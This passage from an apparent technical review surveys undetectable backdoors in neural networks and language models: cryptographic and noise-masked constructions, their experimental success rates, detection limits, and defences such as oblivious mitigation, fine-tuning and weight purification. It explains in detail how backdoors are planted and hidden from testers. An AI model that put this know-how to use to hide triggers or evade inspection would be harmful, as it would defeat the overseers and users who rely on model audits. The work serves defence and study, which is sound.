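Goldwasser and colleagues outline a similar backdoor for networks built from ReLU units, which output positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The honest algorithm again fills the hidden layer with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The network averages the units' outputs and answers +1 if the average exceeds a threshold.

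The attacker draws each list gᵢ with slightly more spread along a secret direction s. The variance is 1 in every other direction and 1 + θ along s. Activation adds a multiple of s to the input, x′ = x + λs, which makes the values ⟨gᵢ, x′⟩ spread out more widely on both sides of zero. The ReLU units discard the negative side and keep the positive side, so the average rises. If the values have standard deviation σ, the average is about

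σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

An ordinary input of length 1 gives an average of about 0.40. With θ = 1 and λ = 1.5, the same input plus the key gives about 0.94, which passes a threshold of, say, 0.6. The backdoor can turn −1 into +1 but not the reverse.

To find the backdoor, a tester would have to notice the extra spread along s, which involves only a few of the input's numbers. Statisticians call this problem sparse PCA, and the assumption that it is hard comes from the planted clique problem. In that problem, each pair of people in a large group are friends with probability ½, and then someone picks a few people and makes them all friends with one another. If the number of people picked is much smaller than the square root of the group's size, nobody knows an efficient way to tell that friendships were added.

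| | Signature check | Random Fourier features | Random ReLU features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Any | One hidden layer of random cosines | One hidden layer of random ReLU units |
| What the attacker changes | Adds a circuit | The random numbers | The random numbers |
| Who cannot detect it | Testers who only send queries | Testers who read every weight | Testers who read every weight |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Lattice problems are hard | Finding a planted clique is hard |
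| What the key does | Sets the answer | Reverses the answer | Turns −1 into +1 |
| Does one triggered input, seen before and after, reveal the key? | No | Yes | Yes, up to its scale |

### A working version of the Fourier backdoor

The 2022 paper contains proofs but no program. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) describes a program written using only numpy and scipy, two free Python libraries for scientific computing. The researchers, from Old Dominion University and a US National Security Agency laboratory, wanted to know whether an attacker would need specialised cryptographic software. Their result suggests that ordinary programming skills are enough.

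The main test used inputs of 64 numbers, a key that changed 10 of them, 1,200 features and 6,000 training examples. The backdoored model was right 68.8% of the time and a clean model 68.4%, so the backdoor did not reduce accuracy, although neither model was very accurate.

The program generated random lists and kept those for which ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ was close to halfway between whole numbers. The default limit was a distance of 0.1, so it kept about one list in five. An error of up to a tenth of a cycle stops the cosines from reversing exactly, so the key did not always work. Collins and colleagues then tightened the limit to 0.001. They also derived a formula for drawing suitable lists without discarding any.

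| How the program drew the lists | Answers the real key reversed | Answers a random fake key reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep those within 0.1 | 86.9% (82.8% in another run) | 48.9% (49.0%) |
| Keep those within 0.001 | 99.8% | 48.8% |
| Direct formula, within 0.001 | 99.9% | 50.0% |

With the tighter limit, the researchers also varied how much of the input the key changes, from 8% to 50%. The real key reversed at least 99.9% of the answers at every setting.

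They looked for the backdoor with six statistical tests. Three examined the random lists, checking for instance whether the numbers follow a bell curve, and three compared the answers of backdoored and clean models. None found a significant difference. The tests also found no difference between two clean models, which suggests that they don't raise false alarms but does not show that they would detect a badly hidden backdoor.

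These results are good evidence that the backdoor works but weak evidence that it is undetectable. The researchers used general-purpose tests and did not try a detector that adapts its queries to the model's answers. The hardness assumption concerns what happens as the problem grows, and Collins and colleagues do not claim that inputs of 64 or 128 numbers are large enough for it to apply. They also point out that every activation adds the same list of numbers to the input, so a company that logs inputs might notice the repetition.

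### Whether the key gives its holder any advantage

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa raised an objection in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (July 2026). Goldwasser and colleagues proved that nobody can efficiently detect the Fourier backdoor, but not that its key lets the holder do anything other people cannot. Bogdanov and colleagues define a backdoor's strength by comparing what the key holder can achieve with the best an efficient outsider can do. A strength above 1 means the key gives an advantage. They put the strength of the Fourier backdoor below 1, so an outsider can outperform the key holder. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, and give neither a proof nor measurements.

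Goldwasser and colleagues had suggested the opposite. Many models have adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that fool the model even without a backdoor. For an input of d numbers, the 2022 paper puts the size of a natural adversarial change at about √d and the size of the key at d raised to a much smaller power. But the √d figure comes from general theorems that give an upper limit on the distance between a typical input and one that gets a different answer, and a particular model can be fooled by a much smaller change.

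A rough calculation suggests that random Fourier networks are very easy to fool. A shift of length r in a random direction moves each cosine by a random amount, typically about r cycles. The average correlation between a cosine before and after the shift is

e^(−2π²r²)

which is below 1% when r = 0.5. In the main test by Collins and colleagues, the key had length 2√10 ≈ 6.3. An outsider could therefore add random noise less than a tenth as long and turn the model's answer into something close to a coin toss, though the trained weights affect the exact figure. The attacker cannot solve this by choosing a much shorter key. The hardness assumption requires a length of at least 2√d, so the key has to push a typical cosine through several full cycles to gain the half cycle that matters.

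Each fake key reversed about half of the answers. If different fake keys succeed independently, an outsider who tries five of them on one input has about a 97% chance that at least one works. An outsider with a copy of the model can try them in private and submit only one that succeeds. The holder of the real key can skip this search, which helps if they cannot query the model beforehand, but the ability to reverse answers is hardly unique to them.

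The ReLU variant has a similar problem. In the example above, using the key to add a change of length 1.5 raised the average to 0.94. An outsider can raise it to about 1.00 with a change of the same length, by multiplying every number in the input by 2.5. The key gives a higher average only when the change is larger.

None of this affects the proofs of undetectability, but it does weaken Goldwasser and colleagues' broader conclusion about robust models (models that small input changes cannot fool). They argued that if a training method always produced robust models, an attacker could use an undetectable backdoor to make a model that looks just as robust but has an adversarial example close to every input. The Fourier network that Collins and colleagues built is not an example of this, because even an honestly trained network of that kind would not withstand input changes as large as the key.

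The objection is weaker against the signature-based backdoor. Nobody without the private key can activate the circuit, so outsiders can exploit only the weaknesses that the original model already had. If that model was hard to fool, the key gives its holder a power that nobody else has. However, someone who reads the weights may find the circuit. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training method can have a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Later researchers, including Bogdanov and colleagues, have worked on extending undetectable backdoors to deep and pretrained networks.

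## Whether the proofs apply to models in use

The 2022 proofs that a backdoor can escape a tester who reads every weight cover only networks with one hidden layer of random weights. They do not cover the coding assistant, which has billions of trained weights in many layers. Since 2024, several groups have extended these backdoors to deeper networks, while others have proved that some attackers cannot use them.

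### Obfuscated networks and cryptographic circuits

Program obfuscation rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can follow how it works. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) uses a kind called indistinguishability obfuscation. It guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

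They assume that an honest company trains a network in any way it likes and obfuscates it before release. An attacker inside the company can add a backdoor just before the obfuscation. The guarantee does not apply directly, because a backdoored program sometimes gives different outputs from the clean one. The standard way around this uses an intermediate program:

1. Add a check to the clean network. The check feeds part of the input to a generator G, which stretches short strings into much longer ones, and compares the result with a stored random string. Hardly any long string is a possible output of G, so the check almost certainly never passes. The program always behaves like the clean network, and the obfuscated versions look alike.
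2. Replace the stored string with G(s), where s is a secret. If G is a good pseudorandom generator, no efficient test can tell G(s) from a random string, so the programs still look alike. But now anyone who knows s can pass the check.

This works for any type of network, and people who see triggered inputs cannot make new ones. However, honest models must be obfuscated too, because a user who expects ordinary weights, such as those of IBM's Granite models, would immediately notice an obfuscated network. Indistinguishability obfuscation is also far too inefficient for real models, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. Their version for language models also assumes that the attacker has a method for hiding messages in ordinary-looking sentences, because text has no low-order bits in which to hide a key.

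Draguns and co-authors (2024) compiled cryptographic circuits directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) explain in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that nobody can efficiently find an input that triggers this backdoor, even with all the weights, but that the backdoor is not fully undetectable. Someone reading the weights might notice a strange circuit without being able to trigger it, and a publisher could hold back the release on that evidence alone.

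### A sparse change masked by noise

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, come closest to models in use. They alter image classifiers that someone has already trained, including ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer, two standard designs. Such a classifier has an encoder, which turns a picture into a list of d numbers, and one or more final layers, which turn the list into a score for each class. The attack leaves the encoder alone. With a single final layer, it works like this:

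1. Choose a secret direction s that involves only about √d of the d numbers. For ResNet-18, d is 512 and √d is about 22.
2. Search for a faint pattern of pixel changes, at most 24 brightness levels out of 255, that moves the encoder's output along s for any picture.
3. Each class j has a column of weights wⱼ. Replace it with wⱼ + ηⱼ + ξⱼ · s, where ηⱼ is a list of random noise with standard deviation τ, and ξⱼ is a single random number with standard deviation σ.
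4. Give the largest ξⱼ to the class that the attacker wants the model to choose.

If the trigger adds β · s to the encoder's output, the score of class j changes by about β · ξⱼ. Suppose, for illustration, that β is 5, the attacker's class has ξ = 1.6 and another class has ξ = −0.4. The trigger then raises the score of the attacker's class by 8 and lowers the other class's score by 2. An ordinary picture should have little component along s, so its scores should change much less.

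The noise ηⱼ does nothing for the attack itself. It is there for the proof, which compares the backdoored model with a reference copy that has the noise but not the ξⱼ · s term. After subtracting the original weights and dividing by τ, a tester sees columns drawn from one of two distributions:

- reference copy: N(0, I)
- backdoored model: N(0, I + θ · s sᵀ), where θ = σ² / τ²

The first is plain random noise, and the second has extra spread along one hidden direction. Telling them apart is the sparse PCA problem behind the 2022 ReLU backdoor, so an efficient detector would have to solve that problem.

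Choudhary and colleagues argue that any reliable detector must classify the reference copy as clean, because noise this faint rarely changes the model's answers. In their tests, the copy's answers matched the original's on 97.2% to almost 100% of images.

They ran the attack on three networks and three datasets: CIFAR-10 (small photographs), SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs).

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success rate |
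|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | Small convolutional network | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | Vision Transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | Small convolutional network | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
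| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | Vision Transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

They then gave ten backdoored models and ten reference copies of each kind to Neural Cleanse and two newer trigger-inversion tools. They measured each tool's advantage, the gap between the shares of backdoored models and reference copies it flagged. A perfect detector scores 1. The mean was 0.12, and with only ten models of each kind, random guessing would often produce gaps of 0.1 or 0.2. In most settings, one of the tools flagged either all the models or none.

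### Two weak points in the noise attack

On some of the networks, simply measuring a model's accuracy detects backdoors better than these tools do. Choudhary and colleagues report that backdoored models lose 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points of accuracy, though their own results range from 0.2 to 9.1. On CIFAR-10, clean ResNet-18 models had a mean accuracy of 86.8% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, while backdoored ones had a mean of 78.3% with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. If both sets of accuracies follow a bell curve, rejecting every model below 85% would catch about 94% of the backdoored models and wrongly reject about 0.1% of the clean ones, an advantage of 0.94.

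A publisher that trained the model knows what accuracy to expect and can apply such a rule before signing. The rule fails against the Vision Transformer, which lost only 0.2 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 while the attack worked 99.6% of the time.

Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, and the reference copies were as accurate as the originals to within a quarter of a point. If the proof applied to these ResNet-18 models, an accuracy test could not separate them from their reference copies so easily. The likely reason is the strength of the planted signal. The proof requires θ to be well below

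k · √( log d / c )

where k is the number of entries in the secret direction and c is the number of altered columns. For ResNet-18 with ten classes, this comes to 22 × √(6.2 / 10), or about 17. The experiments used values of θ between 419 and 1,164 times k, which is roughly 9,200 to 25,600.

Choudhary and colleagues reply that the ratio of θ to k does not rise as d grows and is therefore compatible with a theorem about ever larger networks. That may be true, but such a theorem gives no guarantee for the networks they tested. In their experiments, they also chose the secret direction from those in which the encoder responds most strongly to the trigger, so a defender might narrow the search by looking for such directions.

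The other weak point is the noised copy, because anyone who holds the original weights can compare hashes and see that someone has changed the file. The proof covers only the harder task of telling one altered copy from another. A publisher has no reason to accept either altered copy, since nobody at the company meant to add noise.

The original weights would also expose an insider who claimed that the change was harmless noise. With θ at 9,200, the planted part of a ResNet-18 column is typically about 96τ long, and the noise is about √512 · τ, or 23τ. The changes to the ten columns would therefore mostly lie along a single line, whereas pure noise would point in ten unrelated directions.

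This attack therefore suits a dishonest publisher, or a middleman whose customers have never seen the original. It is a poor choice for an employee editing a final checkpoint whose hash the company has recorded.

Eggen and colleagues also object to the noised reference, because its weights do not come from ordinary training. They point out that the proof relies on ReLU units, which many recent networks have replaced with smoother ones. Their own attack adds no noise. They train a classifier with an extra layer before the output, stretch that layer's weights along a direction that already separates two classes, and then merge the extra layer into the output layer so the network keeps its original structure.

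The attack worked on ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer with little loss of accuracy, but Eggen and colleagues only conjecture that it is undetectable. The 2022 argument depends on the weights being random and independent, and trained weights are not independent. Eggen and colleagues also limit their claim to customers who have no clean model for comparison.

### Backdoors that make two inputs collide

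Bogdanov and colleagues offer a guarantee that holds even against testers with unlimited computing power. Their networks can have many layers but must meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a table A of random numbers from a bell curve. The table has n columns and far fewer rows, m, so it compresses n numbers into m. Training never changes it.
- The later layers roughly preserve distances. Two lists of numbers that enter far apart cannot leave very close together, and two that enter close together cannot leave very far apart.
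- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as the brightness of pixels.

The attacker picks a secret list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, and adjusts every row of the table so that multiplying it by z gives almost zero. Leaving out a tiny random remainder, a random row g becomes

a = g − ( ⟨g, z⟩ / n ) · z

Take n = 4, z = (1, −1, 1, 1) and g = (0.8, 0.3, −0.5, 1.2). Then ⟨g, z⟩ = 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.2, so the attacker subtracts 0.3 · z and gets a = (0.5, 0.6, −0.8, 0.9). Now ⟨a, z⟩ = 0.5 − 0.6 − 0.8 + 0.9 = 0.

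The adjustment is much smaller in a long row. The product ⟨g, z⟩ is typically about √n, so each entry changes by about 1/√n. For n = 10,000 that is 0.01, while the entries are typically about 1 in size.

Because A · z is almost zero, A · (x + z) is almost the same as A · x. The two inputs therefore collide, meaning that the later layers receive nearly identical numbers for both and return nearly identical outputs.

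Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the statistical distance between honest and altered networks is about √(m/n). This distance is the largest advantage that any test can have. They measure the backdoor's strength by how much closer the attacker's pairs collide than the best pairs an efficient outsider can find. If β is the most that the later layers can distort distances, the strength is at least about

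2^(n/m) / ( √(nm) · β )

under standard assumptions about lattice problems. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, and leaving out constants and logarithms:

- The distance is √(100 / 10,000) = 0.1. If half of all networks are altered, no tester is right more than 55% of the time.
- The main factor in the strength is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Dividing by √(nm) = 1,000 leaves about 10²⁷, before the distortion.

More compression makes the backdoor both stronger and harder to detect. The missing logarithm matters somewhat, since it would roughly double the distance.

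One simple test comes close to the limit. It adds up the squares of the numbers in the table, which should total about mn = 1,000,000. The attacker's adjustment lowers that total by about m = 100, but the total varies by about 1,400 from one honest table to the next, so a tester can learn almost nothing from a single network. With about 800 networks from an attacker who altered every one, the tester could average the totals and begin to detect the attacker's change.

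The guaranteed strength can fall quickly as networks get deeper. Bogdanov and colleagues use a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative numbers by a factor of 100 instead of replacing them with zero, and the guaranteed strength can fall by the same factor at every layer. A strength that starts at 10²⁷ can fall to about 13 in a network of 13 layers. At 14 layers the theorem no longer guarantees any advantage, although the backdoor may still work.

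In a small experiment with n = 100 and m = 10, multiplying the secret z by the table gave a vector of length 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The shortest length reached by any of three search algorithms was 0.03. The planted collision was much closer than the theorem guarantees at that size, but too close for the theorem's guarantee of undetectability to apply.

The researchers also trained a network on clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST. It compresses each picture's 784 pixels into 256 numbers. √(256/784) is 0.57, so the theorem would allow a tester to be right nearly 80% of the time. The researchers leave the exact distance for later work.

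The key does not let its holder choose what the model does. In the clothing experiment, a picture of an ankle boot and a visibly altered version of it ended up closer together than two ordinary pictures of boots. An attacker could use such a collision to make an image-matching system report a false match, but not to make the coding assistant insert a security hole in one company's files.

Few published models meet the constraints. A classifier reduces its final numbers to a few scores, which breaks the second constraint, so the experiment used a network that only produces lists of numbers for comparing pictures. Ordinary ReLU also breaks the second constraint because it turns every negative number into zero. Developers normally train a language model's first layer, which breaks the first constraint.

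### When learning gives a defence

A defender who cannot find a backdoor in a model might still recognise a triggered input when somebody sends one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
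3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives the wrong answer on x* and differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with x*, and has to say which. The defender can read the whole function.

The trigger has to be random, because an attacker who chose it could make the two cases look exactly alike. Real attackers do choose their triggers, but usually to suit the target, as with the company's copyright notice, rather than to make hiding easier.

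In one defence, the defender labels random inputs with the function received and trains a fresh function on those examples. The examples will almost never include a trigger, so the fresh function imitates f. If the fresh function and the received one give different answers for the suspicious input, the defender rejects it. Repeating this with new examples and taking a majority vote makes a mistake less likely.

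With unlimited computing power, the defender fails with a probability of about ε times the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, and it tends to grow with the number of weights. If the VC dimension is a trillion and the trigger is as rare as one particular sequence of five tokens, about one in 3 × 10²², the probability of failure is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. So the defender has enough information to recognise the trigger, and the obstacle is computing time.

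Christiano and colleagues prove that every class of functions that can be learned efficiently has an efficient defence, as do some classes that can't be. For small decision trees (flowcharts of yes-or-no questions) with uniformly random inputs, checking an input takes no longer than running the tree once. No efficient defence exists for circuits of moderate size in general if indistinguishability obfuscation and related tools exist.

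Neural networks can simulate any such circuit, so the negative result covers them in the worst case. In that case, someone has deliberately built obfuscated code into the network. The proof does not show whether ordinary training produces networks that are as hard to defend.

### What poisoned labels cannot install

An attacker who only supplies training data has no direct way to build such a network. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this limits the backdoors such an attacker can plant. Let V be the trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 when the input x should set off the backdoor. The theorem covers attacks in which V influences training only through the labels (the answers attached to examples) of the poisoned examples. The attacker may choose the kinds of input, such as text containing a trigger phrase, but these must be the same in training and in use.

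The proof is short. The attacker's sample is

S = { (x₁, V(x₁)), …, (xₘ, V(xₘ)) }

Let Train(S) be the model that comes out of training, and let B(M, x) = 1 when model M gives the malicious answer on x. Now define

h(x) = B( Train(S), x )

If the attack works, the model gives the malicious answer when V(x) = 1 and a normal answer otherwise, so h agrees with V on nearly every input. The attacker's training run has therefore taken labelled examples of V and produced a close copy of V, which is what a learning algorithm does. Two things follow:

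- A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get an equally good copy of the rule.
- If no efficient algorithm can learn V, no efficient training run can install it through labels.

The second point rules out a backdoor like the 2022 signature check. A rule like "fire when the input carries a valid signature" is useful to an attacker because nobody can learn it from examples, which also prevents the model from learning it that way.

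Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the attacker held a secret list of weights w. The backdoor was meant to fire when

⟨w, x⟩ mod 1,024 ≥ 512

With a sparse secret, w picks out one position, so the rule might be "fire when the seventh number is at least 512". With a dense secret, all 16 weights are random. The attacker trained each model on 10,000 triggers along with non-triggers. The defender trained a copy of the same base model on an equally large labelled sample to recognise triggers, a task on which guessing would score 50%.

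| Secret | Attacker's model on its training examples | Attacker's model on new inputs | Defender's copy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Dense | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Both secrets were equally hidden from the defender, but only the sparse one produced a working backdoor, and the defender reconstructed that backdoor almost as well as the attacker had installed it. With the dense secret, the models memorised many of their examples without learning the rule. This shows only that ordinary training fails on such a rule. Other methods might succeed, because a list of 16 numbers is too short for cryptographic security.

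Kaneko also ran three published attacks whose triggers are sentence structure, writing style or word patterns. The attackers' models averaged 79% to 90% accuracy, and the defenders' copies averaged 80% to 88%.

The theorem assumes that the defender already has the labelled observations. For the coding assistant, that means a large collection of prompts, each labelled by whether it contains the trigger. A publisher deciding whether to sign has no such collection and may not suspect a backdoor. After an attack, investigators might build such a collection from the affected company's logs.

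Trigger inversion can sometimes supply the observations. Kaneko tried this with a backdoor that needed several secret strings to appear together. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender usually needed about three times as many. With ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search was easier than a publisher's would be because the defender knew what the malicious answer looked like.

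### Which attackers the proofs cover

Before signing, an attacker's access determines which of these results matters.

| How the backdoor enters | Who could do this before signing | What researchers have established |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned examples | An outsider, or a contributor of fine-tuning data | Training cannot install a trigger rule that is hard to learn |
| Training inputs crafted with a secret key | A contributor who controls whole examples | Kaneko's theorem does not apply, but no known attack hides a backdoor cryptographically this way |
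| Random numbers used in training | An insider who controls the training code | Undetectable backdoors in networks with one random hidden layer, and nearly undetectable ones in some deeper networks |
| Finished weights | An employee with write access, or an intruder in the release process | Backdoors in image classifiers that are hard to tell from a noised copy, in theory; transformer circuits that nobody can trigger without the key |
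| An obfuscated release | A company that delivers obfuscated networks | Undetectable backdoors in any type of network, if honest releases are obfuscated too |
| A key sent along with the prompt | The developer of an application | A defender who sees the whole prompt can read the key |

The impossibility results cover attackers who control the weights or the randomness of training, but not those who can only add mislabelled or misleading examples to the training data, such as someone who buys a tutorial site's expired domain. Every current scanner may still miss a backdoor planted this way, because testers don't know what to look for, but no proof rules out a better scanner.

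The attackers that the proofs cover are also the ones a publisher's own controls can stop most directly. The recorded hash of the final checkpoint exposes any later edit to the weights. Randomness is harder to control, but in the network that Bogdanov and colleagues describe, the random first layer never changes. A publisher could therefore generate it from a seed chosen in public, and anyone could generate it again and compare. An attacker would then have to find a seed that happens to produce a backdoored first layer, which is practically impossible for a strong backdoor.

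These controls protect users from an insider or an intruder, but not from a publisher that plants the backdoor itself. Nobody has yet proved that a dishonest publisher could hide a backdoor in an ordinary language model, like the coding assistant, from every efficient test of the weights. The proof for language models relies on obfuscation, and the transformer circuits are hard to trigger but might still be found.

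## Whether a backdoor can be removed without being found

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable, but a backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) describe a defence that queries the model at random points and works out a safe answer from the replies, without checking whether the model has a backdoor. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there were none.

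### What oblivious defence guarantees

A program that carries out this defence is a mitigator. A local mitigator takes one input x* and returns one corrected answer y*, while a global mitigator produces a whole new model. The definition compares the mitigator's answers with a reference function g, which depends on the real-world task but not on the suspect model f. For models that output a number, suppose f is within δ₀ of the truth on all but a share ε of ordinary inputs. The mitigator must then meet two conditions:

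1. Accuracy: on an ordinary input, y* is within δ₁ of the truth, except with a probability of about ε.
2. Security: for every input x*, including one that the attacker chose, Pr[ |y* − g(x*)| ≥ δ₁ ] ≤ μ(s)

Here s sets how often the mitigator repeats its work, and μ(s) shrinks faster than any power of 1/s. So no change the attacker made to f can move the answer by much more than the margin δ₁.

The defender needs a model that is accurate on ordinary inputs, and can check this with clean labelled examples. Confirming an error rate of ε requires a number of examples that grows as 1/ε², so a rate of about 1% takes on the order of 10,000 examples. The defender also has to assume that the true answers follow a suitable kind of rule, such as a linear one. This is the only security assumption, but the defender has no general way to check it. The proof holds however the attacker built the backdoor,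 and the mitigator never reads the weights.

### A worked example with a linear rule

Suppose the bank's loan model computes a score from two numbers, a and b, each between 0 and 100. The true rule is 2a + 3b + 10, so an application with a = 40 and b = 20 should score 150. The attacker has made the model return 900 instead.

The mitigator ignores that answer. It picks two random points on a straight line from the application, both on the same side. A linear function changes at a constant rate along any line, so two answers are enough to calculate a third. If the points x and x′ are r and r′ steps from x*, the estimate is

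y* = ( r′ · f(x) − r · f(x′) ) / ( r′ − r )

The table shows five such lines with invented values. The attacker has also corrupted the model's answer at one of the random points, and another answer has a small error that the attacker didn't cause.

| Points | Steps from (40, 20) | Model's answers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 30) and (70, 50) | 1 and 3 | 200 and 300 | 150 |
| (30, 25) and (20, 30) | 1 and 2 | 145 and 140 | 150 |
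| (45, 15) and (55, 5) | 1 and 3 | 945 (should be 145) and 135 | 1,350 |
| (60, 20) and (80, 20) | 1 and 2 | 191 (should be 190) and 230 | 152 |
| (40, 40) and (40, 70) | 2 and 5 | 210 and 300 | 150 |

The median is 150, the correct score. Each point, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the square, so the attacker cannot steer the mitigator towards corrupted answers. If 1% of the model's answers are corrupted and the rest are exact, each line has at most a 2% chance of containing a corrupted answer. With 21 lines, the median can be wrong only if at least 11 of them contain one, and the chance of that is below one in ten trillion.

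A simpler method from the 1980s would add f(u) and f(x* − u) for a random u. That works for numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, but here u = (70, 50) would give x* − u = (−30, −30), which is not a valid application.

The mitigator must also favour distant points. In a ball with ten dimensions, only about 0.1% of the volume lies within half a radius of the centre, but half of the points spaced evenly along a line from the centre to the edge would fall there. An attacker who corrupted that region could then spoil far too many estimates. Randomized smoothing, a common defence that averages the model's answers close to x*, has the same weakness. An attacker can defeat it by corrupting the whole neighbourhood without noticeably lowering the model's accuracy.

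### Which functions it works for

Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for four kinds of task, all with inputs spread evenly over their range. The table leaves out constants, and n is the number of inputs.

| True answers are close to | Mitigator returns | Mitigator uses | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function | One answer | About s queries | Errors grow by a factor of n |
| A linear function plus harmless random noise | One answer | Queries and labelled examples | Errors grow by a factor of n^(9/10) |
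| A polynomial of degree d | One answer | About d · s queries | Errors grow by a factor of (nd²)^d |
| A yes-or-no rule made of a few strong terms | A new model | Queries and labelled examples | The suspect model must be extremely accurate |

For a linear rule with 1,000 inputs, the first theorem allows errors to grow by a factor of 20,000, so it guarantees a final error of at most 1 only if the model's ordinary errors are below 1/20,000. For a polynomial of degree 3, the factor is about 700 billion. The attacker can also choose where the answer falls within the allowed margin. The second method removes any consistent bias, though the attacker may still be able to make the answers more variable.

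The global mitigator works on rules that depend on only a few inputs, and on shallow decision trees. Both can be written as a weighted sum of terms, each the product of a few inputs. The mitigator queries the model to find which terms matter, discards the model's weights for them and estimates new ones from clean examples. An attacker who kept the model accurate enough cannot have changed which terms matter. With 1,024 inputs and at most ten in each term, a standard method of learning the rule from scratch could take around 10³⁰ steps, and the mitigator needs far fewer. But it requires the suspect model to be wrong on no more than about one input in a million.

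For simple scoring models, this guarantee is impressive because it covers backdoors that no efficient test could find. It does not extend to the coding assistant, because the correct program for one prompt is not a linear function of the correct programs for other prompts, and nobody has found a similar rule that would let a mitigator reconstruct it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real models.

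### Fine-tuning as a repair

The usual repair is to train the suspect model further on clean data in the hope of removing the backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues tried this on their backdoored image classifiers. It reduced the attack success rate much more in some configurations than in others, and they consider it unreliable on its own.

The results for language models are worse. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), one training pass through the defender's clean data only lowered the average attack success rate across 17 models from 100% to 99%. The models stayed just as accurate on clean prompts, so an ordinary test would not have shown that the repair had failed. An automatic edit that first guesses the trigger from the weights repaired 14 of the 17 models without much damage, but it used a clean reference model and depended on finding the trigger.

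This is probably, again, because clean examples don't contain the trigger. More training or larger steps might overwrite the backdoor, but they could also overwrite useful skills.

### Three methods reported in November 2026

On 8 November 2026, Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, described three ways to disable a backdoor before anyone triggers it.

The first cleans LoRA adapters by removing the directions through which the trigger acts. If u is such a direction, of length 1, and v is a change that the adapter makes to the model's calculation, the cleaned change is

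v′ = v − ⟨u, v⟩ · u

Removing the part of v = (5, 2) that lies along u = (1, 0) leaves (0, 2). The attack success rate fell from almost 100% to below 10% without retraining.

That repair may not survive further fine-tuning. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) tested the same kind of projection along with several other edits to the weights. Its version of the projection, which removes a single direction from each part of the adapter, cut the backdoor's success rate to zero on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. But the backdoor returned after one epoch of further training (a full pass through the training data), as it did with every other weight edit tested.

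The second method works during fine-tuning. Developers add several specialised blocks to the model and steer any malicious behaviour into one of them, then switch that block off by setting one control value to zero. Antipov reports that in most tests, across four families of models, the attack success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%. The method could protect a publisher whose fine-tuning data is poisoned, but not a user who receives a finished model.

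The third method requires the least from the defender, who needs neither the trigger nor a clean model for comparison. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) first located a backdoor within Meta's Llama 2 7B. Each layer of such a model has an attention part and an MLP, which processes each word's information separately. The backdoor still worked after they undid the attacker's changes to the attention parts, but it stopped working when they undid the changes to the MLPs in at least 12 consecutive layers. They had to undo that many because the backdoor was stored redundantly.

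Their repair looks for the parts of the MLPs that backdoors tend to use:

1. Make six pairs of copies of the suspect model. Fine-tune one copy in each pair on clean data, and the other on the same data plus a new backdoor, such as answering "You are garbage!" to the word PurpleWolf.
2. Subtract the clean copy's weights from the backdoored copy's. Both copies started from the suspect model, so any backdoor it already had largely cancels out.
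3. Score each channel (a small group of weights) by how much the six new backdoors changed it and whether they changed it in similar ways.
4. Reset the channels with the highest scores in the suspect model: 3% of them in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in a 13-billion-parameter version.
5. Fine-tune the model on about 200 clean examples to restore its ordinary abilities.

If Δᵢⱼ is the change that backdoor i makes to channel j, the score of that channel is

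sⱼ = average of ‖Δᵢⱼ‖ + 0.01 × average of max( 0, cos(Δᵢⱼ, Δₖⱼ) )

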